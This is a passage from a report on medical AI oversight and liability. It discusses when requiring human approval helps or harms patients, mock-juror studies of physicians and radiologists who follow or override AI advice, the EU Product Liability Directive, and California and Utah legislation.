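These roles can conflict. A mandatory pause may prevent a hasty operation but harm someone having a stroke. A genetic counsellor can explain a report well without the expertise to correct it. Crootof and colleagues also find it predictable that the AMA prefers the term "augmented intelligence", since doctors have an interest in keeping a role for themselves. That interest is a reason to ask for evidence that the doctor's role helps patients, though it doesn't make the AMA's safety arguments wrong.

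An organisation that promises that a human will make the final decision should therefore state what that person is there to do, and give them what they need to do it. Someone who is there to correct errors (a corrective role) needs the original evidence and time to study it. Someone who is there to protect the patient's dignity (a dignitary role) needs contact with the patient. If no one can name a role beyond "stand-in", where the person is there only to show that a human was involved, the promise does little to protect patients.

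### When insisting on a person harms patients

Some patients would be better off if nobody had to approve the machine's output, provided that the system is more accurate than the reviewer at the task, the reviewer's changes do more harm than good, and waiting for the reviewer delays care. Under those conditions, requiring approval gives patients someone to hold responsible but also makes them more likely to be harmed.

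The premises about accuracy are sometimes true, as they were in the CORA study of skin disease. A person in the loop might also make the system less consistent or more biased, according to a post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*.

Delay can do harm even if the reviewer never makes a mistake. Suppose 1,000 people with diabetes need eye screening and 100 of them have diabetic eye disease. Software with the 87.2% sensitivity that IDx-DR achieved in its trial could screen them all at the clinic and would find about 87 cases and miss 13. A perfect specialist who had time for only 700 randomly chosen patients would find about 70 and miss 30. The software would also wrongly refer about 84 people without eye disease, but a rule requiring the specialist to read every image would leave about 17 more people with undetected disease.

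*Humans in the Loop* has coauthors who disagree about how much people add. Price has argued elsewhere that medical AI will do tremendous good and that physicians often won't improve it. Kaminski has argued that algorithmic decisions are not necessarily better than human ones and also depend on flawed human decisions.

The case against human decisions is partly right. When a task is narrow, the software's error rate is known, and delay is dangerous, requiring a person to approve every result can do more harm than letting the software decide. The clinic in the example should use the software, as long as someone monitors its errors and patients with symptoms or doubts can still see an eye doctor.

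But each premise needs evidence from the setting where the system will work, since written test cases and average scores can make it look safer than it is. Hospitals can also often reduce delay while still having a person make the decision. For example, a hospital can let the software trigger safe, reversible steps, such as repeating a blood test, while a clinician decides on surgery.

The case for letting the software screen for eye disease also doesn't extend to treatment. Once the disease threatens a patient's sight, someone has to ask her which risks she will accept and whether she can return for regular appointments, because the choice between laser treatment and repeated eye injections depends partly on her answers.

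## Who is liable when the clinician and the system disagree

If the pharmacist who has 54 seconds for each flag dismisses a correct warning about a fatal dose, the patient's family can sue her, the hospital that set her workload and the company that made the software. Courts have decided few cases like this, so lawyers have to predict the outcome from older law and experiments with mock jurors.

### What a patient has to prove

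A patient who sues for negligence over a missed brain bleed has to show that the radiologist owed her a duty of care, which follows from his reading her scan. She also has to show that he breached that duty by falling below the standard of care for radiologists, and that the breach caused her harm. If the bleed was already too large to treat, the claim may fail even though he missed it.

In the United States, a lay jury commonly decides whether there was a breach, after hearing experts hired by each side. German courts usually appoint an independent expert, whose opinion often settles the question.

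*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) applies these rules to AI advice. Its example is a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital uses AI to recommend a chemotherapy dose. In a later experiment based on this example, the standard dose was 900 mg every three weeks and the unusual dose was 4,500 mg.

The table applies their reasoning to four cases. The last column is a prediction, because using such a tool is not yet standard care in most of medicine.

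| | Liability now | If using the tool becomes standard care |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, clinician follows | Usually none, because the patient gets the right treatment | Usually none |
| AI right, clinician overrides | The clinician, if the AI recommended the standard dose; probably nobody, if the clinician gave the standard dose against the AI's advice | The clinician, unless there was a good reason to override |
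| AI wrong, clinician follows | The clinician, if the dose was unusual; probably not the clinician, if it was standard | Less often the clinician, unless the mistake was easy to see; a claim against the maker or hospital becomes more important |
| AI wrong, clinician overrides | Usually none, unless the clinician's own choice was careless and did harm | The same, though the clinician may have to explain the override |

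Under current law, liability depends more on whether the treatment was standard than on whether the AI was right. A doctor who gives 900 mg when the AI correctly recommended 4,500 mg would probably not be liable, even if the higher dose would have saved the patient. Radiology Business reports that Price and colleagues concluded that the safest way for doctors to use AI is to confirm what they would have done anyway. Patients then lose the benefit of the AI when its recommendation is better than the doctor's.

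According to HealthExec, they expected this to change in stages, with doctors able to defend an unusual treatment by pointing to the AI's advice well before courts held anyone liable for rejecting such advice.

### Mock jurors and the chemotherapy dose

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this with the chemotherapy example. In March 2020, they showed US adults one of four versions of the case. The AI recommended either the standard or the unusual dose, the physician followed or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. Higher ratings imply less liability. The final sample was 1,356 participants, after excluding people who failed comprehension checks.

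Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 US adults and 1,358 German adults (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They also recruited 248 German physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts.

| AI's advice and physician's response | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians | German adults |
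|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, followed | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, rejected | Unusual | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Unusual dose, followed | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 | about 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

Every group gave its lowest rating to the physician who rejected standard advice, and so departed from both the AI and normal practice. Comparing the first and last rows isolates the AI's influence better, because both physicians gave the standard dose. American participants still rated the one who had rejected the AI's advice lower, by 1.22 points in 2020 and 0.42 in 2023. If real jurors think the same way, standard care protects a doctor less than Price and colleagues supposed.

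Rejecting an AI's recommendation of an unusual dose doesn't seem to make the physician safer from liability. In 2020, following that advice earned a slightly higher rating. In 2023, the difference among Americans was close to zero. Tacconelli and colleagues also call the two choices equivalent for German physicians, but the 90% confidence interval extends to 0.67 points in favour of following the AI, so there could be a sizeable preference.

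The replication showed the same pattern, but the effect was weaker. Rejecting standard advice lowered American participants' rating by 1.90 points in 2020 and by only 0.71 in 2023. Both studies excluded many participants, about a third in 2020 and nearly half of the Americans in 2023.

### The missed bleed

The radiology experiments more closely match the disagreements this report has mostly described, in which software flags something and a person sees nothing. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that Bernstein and colleagues presented more than 1,300 people with a malpractice case about a radiologist who missed an abnormality. One version, read by 652 adults, concerned a brain bleed. The figures below come from Nonalgorithmic and from Xi and Shroff's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial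 intelligence* (2025).

| What participants learned about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist didn't use AI | 56.3% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50.0% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| The AI flagged the bleed, but half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every scenario. Compared with no AI, a correct flag raised the share of people who sided against him by almost 17 percentage points, and information about false alarms more than cancelled that increase. The false-alarm figure is one minus the positive predictive value, so a hospital that measures it for its own patients also gives its radiologists evidence for their defence. That evidence would help them much less at a hospital where 95% of flags are correct.

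In a 2026 follow-up in *Nature Health*, the same group varied whether the radiologist had read the scan once or twice. All 282 participants read that the AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had missed it. When he had read the scan only once, after the flag, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient, according to AJMC (2026). When he had read it both before and after seeing the AI's output, 74 of 140 (53%) did. The difference is 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33).

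Reading first may protect the radiologist in court, whether or not it improves accuracy. The researchers don't know whether a second reading would help when the AI also misses the abnormality.

Participants in these studies answered questions about a short written case, without hearing opposing experts or discussing the case with other jurors. The radiology experiments also concerned missed findings, so they can't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed a false flag and sent a healthy patient for surgery.

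### Deferring to the flag, or writing down why not

Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the team's earlier finding that mock jurors were less likely to hold a radiologist liable if he had agreed with the AI. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to agree with the software. But if the Geneva radiologists had agreed with every AI flag on the head scans they read, they would have reported 101 bleeds that did not exist. Some of those patients might have had repeat scans or gone without blood thinners they needed.

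Hindsight adds to the pressure. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that jurors find it hard to excuse a trained specialist for missing an abnormality once someone has pointed it out on the image. An AI flag points out the abnormality before the clinician makes a final decision. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some hospitals also keep the AI's findings permanently in the image archive. A patient's lawyer could later find them there.

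Bizcommunity's *Why ChatGPT can’t get you out of a medical malpractice claim*, a commentary from a malpractice insurance perspective, advises practitioners to record why they agreed or disagreed with the tool and what they did next. A note such as "bright line is a calcified membrane, unchanged since the March scan" shows that the radiologist looked and gives an expert specific reasoning to assess, whereas "AI flag reviewed, disagree" would add little. The mock-juror studies did not test whether such notes change verdicts.

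### Claims against the hospital and the maker

A hospital usually has to pay for its employees' negligence. It can also be negligent itself, for instance if it chose software that nobody had tested on patients like its own, set the threshold too high, or gave a pharmacist 20 hours of checking to do in six. The patient would still have to show that a careful hospital would have acted differently and that this would have prevented the harm.

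A patient harmed by defective software may be able to sue its maker under product liability law, which in many legal systems doesn't require proof that the maker was careless. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. Many American courts also let the maker of a medical product meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor, so a clear statement of the software's limits can shift responsibility to the clinician. Federal law blocks many state-law claims over devices that passed the FDA's most demanding review, but most AI devices reach the market through a less demanding route and are less protected.

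Proving the defect is hard too. The systematic review *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* notes that it is difficult to establish what caused a mistake when nobody can see how the system reached its output. A single missed bleed is also weak evidence of a defect if the maker had disclosed that the software misses one in six.

Contracts then determine who pays. A vendor's licence may require clinicians to verify every output, or it may cap what the vendor owes the hospital. If a court awards a patient $2 million against the hospital for an error that began in the software, and the licence caps the vendor's share at one year's fee of $100,000, the hospital or its insurer pays the other $1.9 million. The patient never signed the licence, so it generally can't stop her from suing the vendor directly. In AJMC (2026), a law professor expected software companies to be better placed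 than others to protect themselves from liability. Hospitals and vendors rarely publish their contracts, so it is unclear how common these terms are. Some companies accept more responsibility, as the maker of the autonomous eye-screening system does when clinics use it as instructed.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product, whether a hospital installs it or uses it over the internet. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

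The patient has to show that the software was defective and that the defect harmed her. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, and a defect or its causal role is likely, the court can presume it. The maker can also be liable for defects that come from its updates, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

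Two other provisions prevent the maker from excluding its liability to the injured person by contract, and from reducing that liability because someone else's action or omission contributed to the harm. If defective software recommends a dangerous dose and a doctor carelessly approves it, the patient can claim the full amount from the maker, which may then try to recover part of it from the doctor or hospital.

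The directive doesn't change the doctor's own liability, which still depends on national law. A system that gives a wrong output is defective under the directive only if it was less safe than people are entitled to expect. Software already on the market generally stays under the old 1985 directive unless someone substantially modifies it.

England and Wales have not followed the EU. Phillips (2026) explains in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* that courts there have held that software is not a "product" under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The Act would probably cover AI built into a physical device, but it would not cover AI sold by itself. Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors against claims, fears that this leaves clinicians as a "liability sink", a term similar to "moral crumple zone".

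### California's AB 2575

California's legislature tried to use AB 2575 to address both the pressure on clinicians and the temptation to blame them. The bill prohibited employers from retaliating against a worker "based solely on" their decision to override or rely on clinical decision support, and it let workers complain to the state's Labor Commissioner.

AB 2575's liability rule concerned superseding cause, a defence in which a defendant argues that someone else's later act broke the link between its own conduct and the harm. According to the California Legislature's digest, existing law already stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The bill would also have stopped those who developed, modified, selected or deployed clinical decision support from arguing that a health worker's failure to override it ended their liability.

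In the pharmacist's case, the hospital could not have avoided liability by arguing that she should have caught a mistaken output. The family would still have had to prove that the hospital or the system's maker was at fault, and the pharmacist could still have been liable for her own carelessness.

National Nurses United (2026) supported the bill as a way to stop companies from scapegoating health workers. A California Hospital Association spokesman objected in Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575 rage against the machine* that a clinician who harmed a patient by overriding the software would be shielded from remedial action. Assemblymember Ortega, the bill's author, replied that clinicians would still have to meet the standard of care. The California Medical Association, the state's main doctors' group, also opposed the bill, although it was meant to protect both doctors and nurses.

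Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. He objected that the Labor Commissioner lacked the expertise to judge clinical standards and, according to Holland & Knight, that the "solely based on" test was impractical. An employer that disciplines a nurse for overriding a sepsis alert can usually cite another reason, such as late paperwork. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) notes that the veto message did not discuss the liability rule, so Newsom's view of it is unknown. AB 1979, which he signed the same day, protects clinicians' independent judgment but does not settle who is liable when that judgment is wrong.

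### Utah's draft

Utah's draft law would give clinicians more direct protection from patients' claims. According to Nonalgorithmic, using AI or not using it would not by itself breach the standard of care. If a clinician acted on an output that proved wrong, the court would presume that the clinician had met the standard unless something in the system could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient could overturn this presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught the error.

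The presumption would not cover the hospital or the developer. When a system acts before a clinician reviews its output, a patient could sue whoever controls it for malpractice, as if they were a health care provider. That includes the developer and anyone with the authority or practical ability to configure or disable the system, which could mean the hospital. The patient could recover the full amount from any of them. Companies operating under a temporary agreement with the state, as Doctronic does, could not use that agreement to avoid malpractice claims.

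| | California's AB 2575 (vetoed) | Utah's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician follows a wrong output | Ordinary negligence rules | Presumed careful, if the error wasn't reasonably detectable |
| Clinician overrides a right output | Protected from retaliation at work, but not from the patient's claim | The override is not a breach by itself, but there is no presumption in the clinician's favour |
| Hospital or maker blames the clinician | Could not argue that a failure to override ended its liability | Gets no protection from the clinician's presumption |
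| Employer's pressure | No retaliation based solely on the choice | No requirement to use the tool as a condition of employment |

Utah's presumption helps clinicians who follow the software but not those who reject it. That is fair to a clinician who could not have seen the software's mistake, but it adds to the incentive to agree. NewsBreak reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association decided to seek protection for physicians who decline to follow an AI's recommendation. A law with only that protection could shield careless overrides. Legislators could avoid both problems by giving the same presumption to any clinician who records a sound reason when deciding, whether they follow the software or reject it.

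The draft also leaves juries to decide what "reasonably" means. The pharmacist could have detected the error if she had opened the patient's record, but perhaps not in 54 seconds. If the jury considers only what a careful person with enough time would have seen on the screen, she loses the presumption because of a workload she did not choose.

### What courts have yet to decide

Tacconelli and colleagues used an experiment partly because there are still too few real negligence cases involving medical AI. The lawsuits against Cigna and UnitedHealth concern what insurers promised to do, so they won't establish when a doctor may override a flag. Most malpractice claims settle, and a settlement sets no precedent. But claims involving AI may come sooner than they did for older technologies. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites Berlin's figures for Cook County, Illinois, where the first lawsuit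 came more than ten years after the introduction of ultrasound, eight years after CT and four after MRI.

Courts have not yet decided how strongly a correct flag counts as evidence of breach, or when a hospital is negligent for choosing a threshold that the maker allows. EU courts will have to decide how many mistakes medical software can make before it counts as defective. American judges will have to decide whether jurors may hear how often a tool raises false alarms. In Bernstein's experiment, giving participants that information changed the share who sided with the patient by 24 percentage points.
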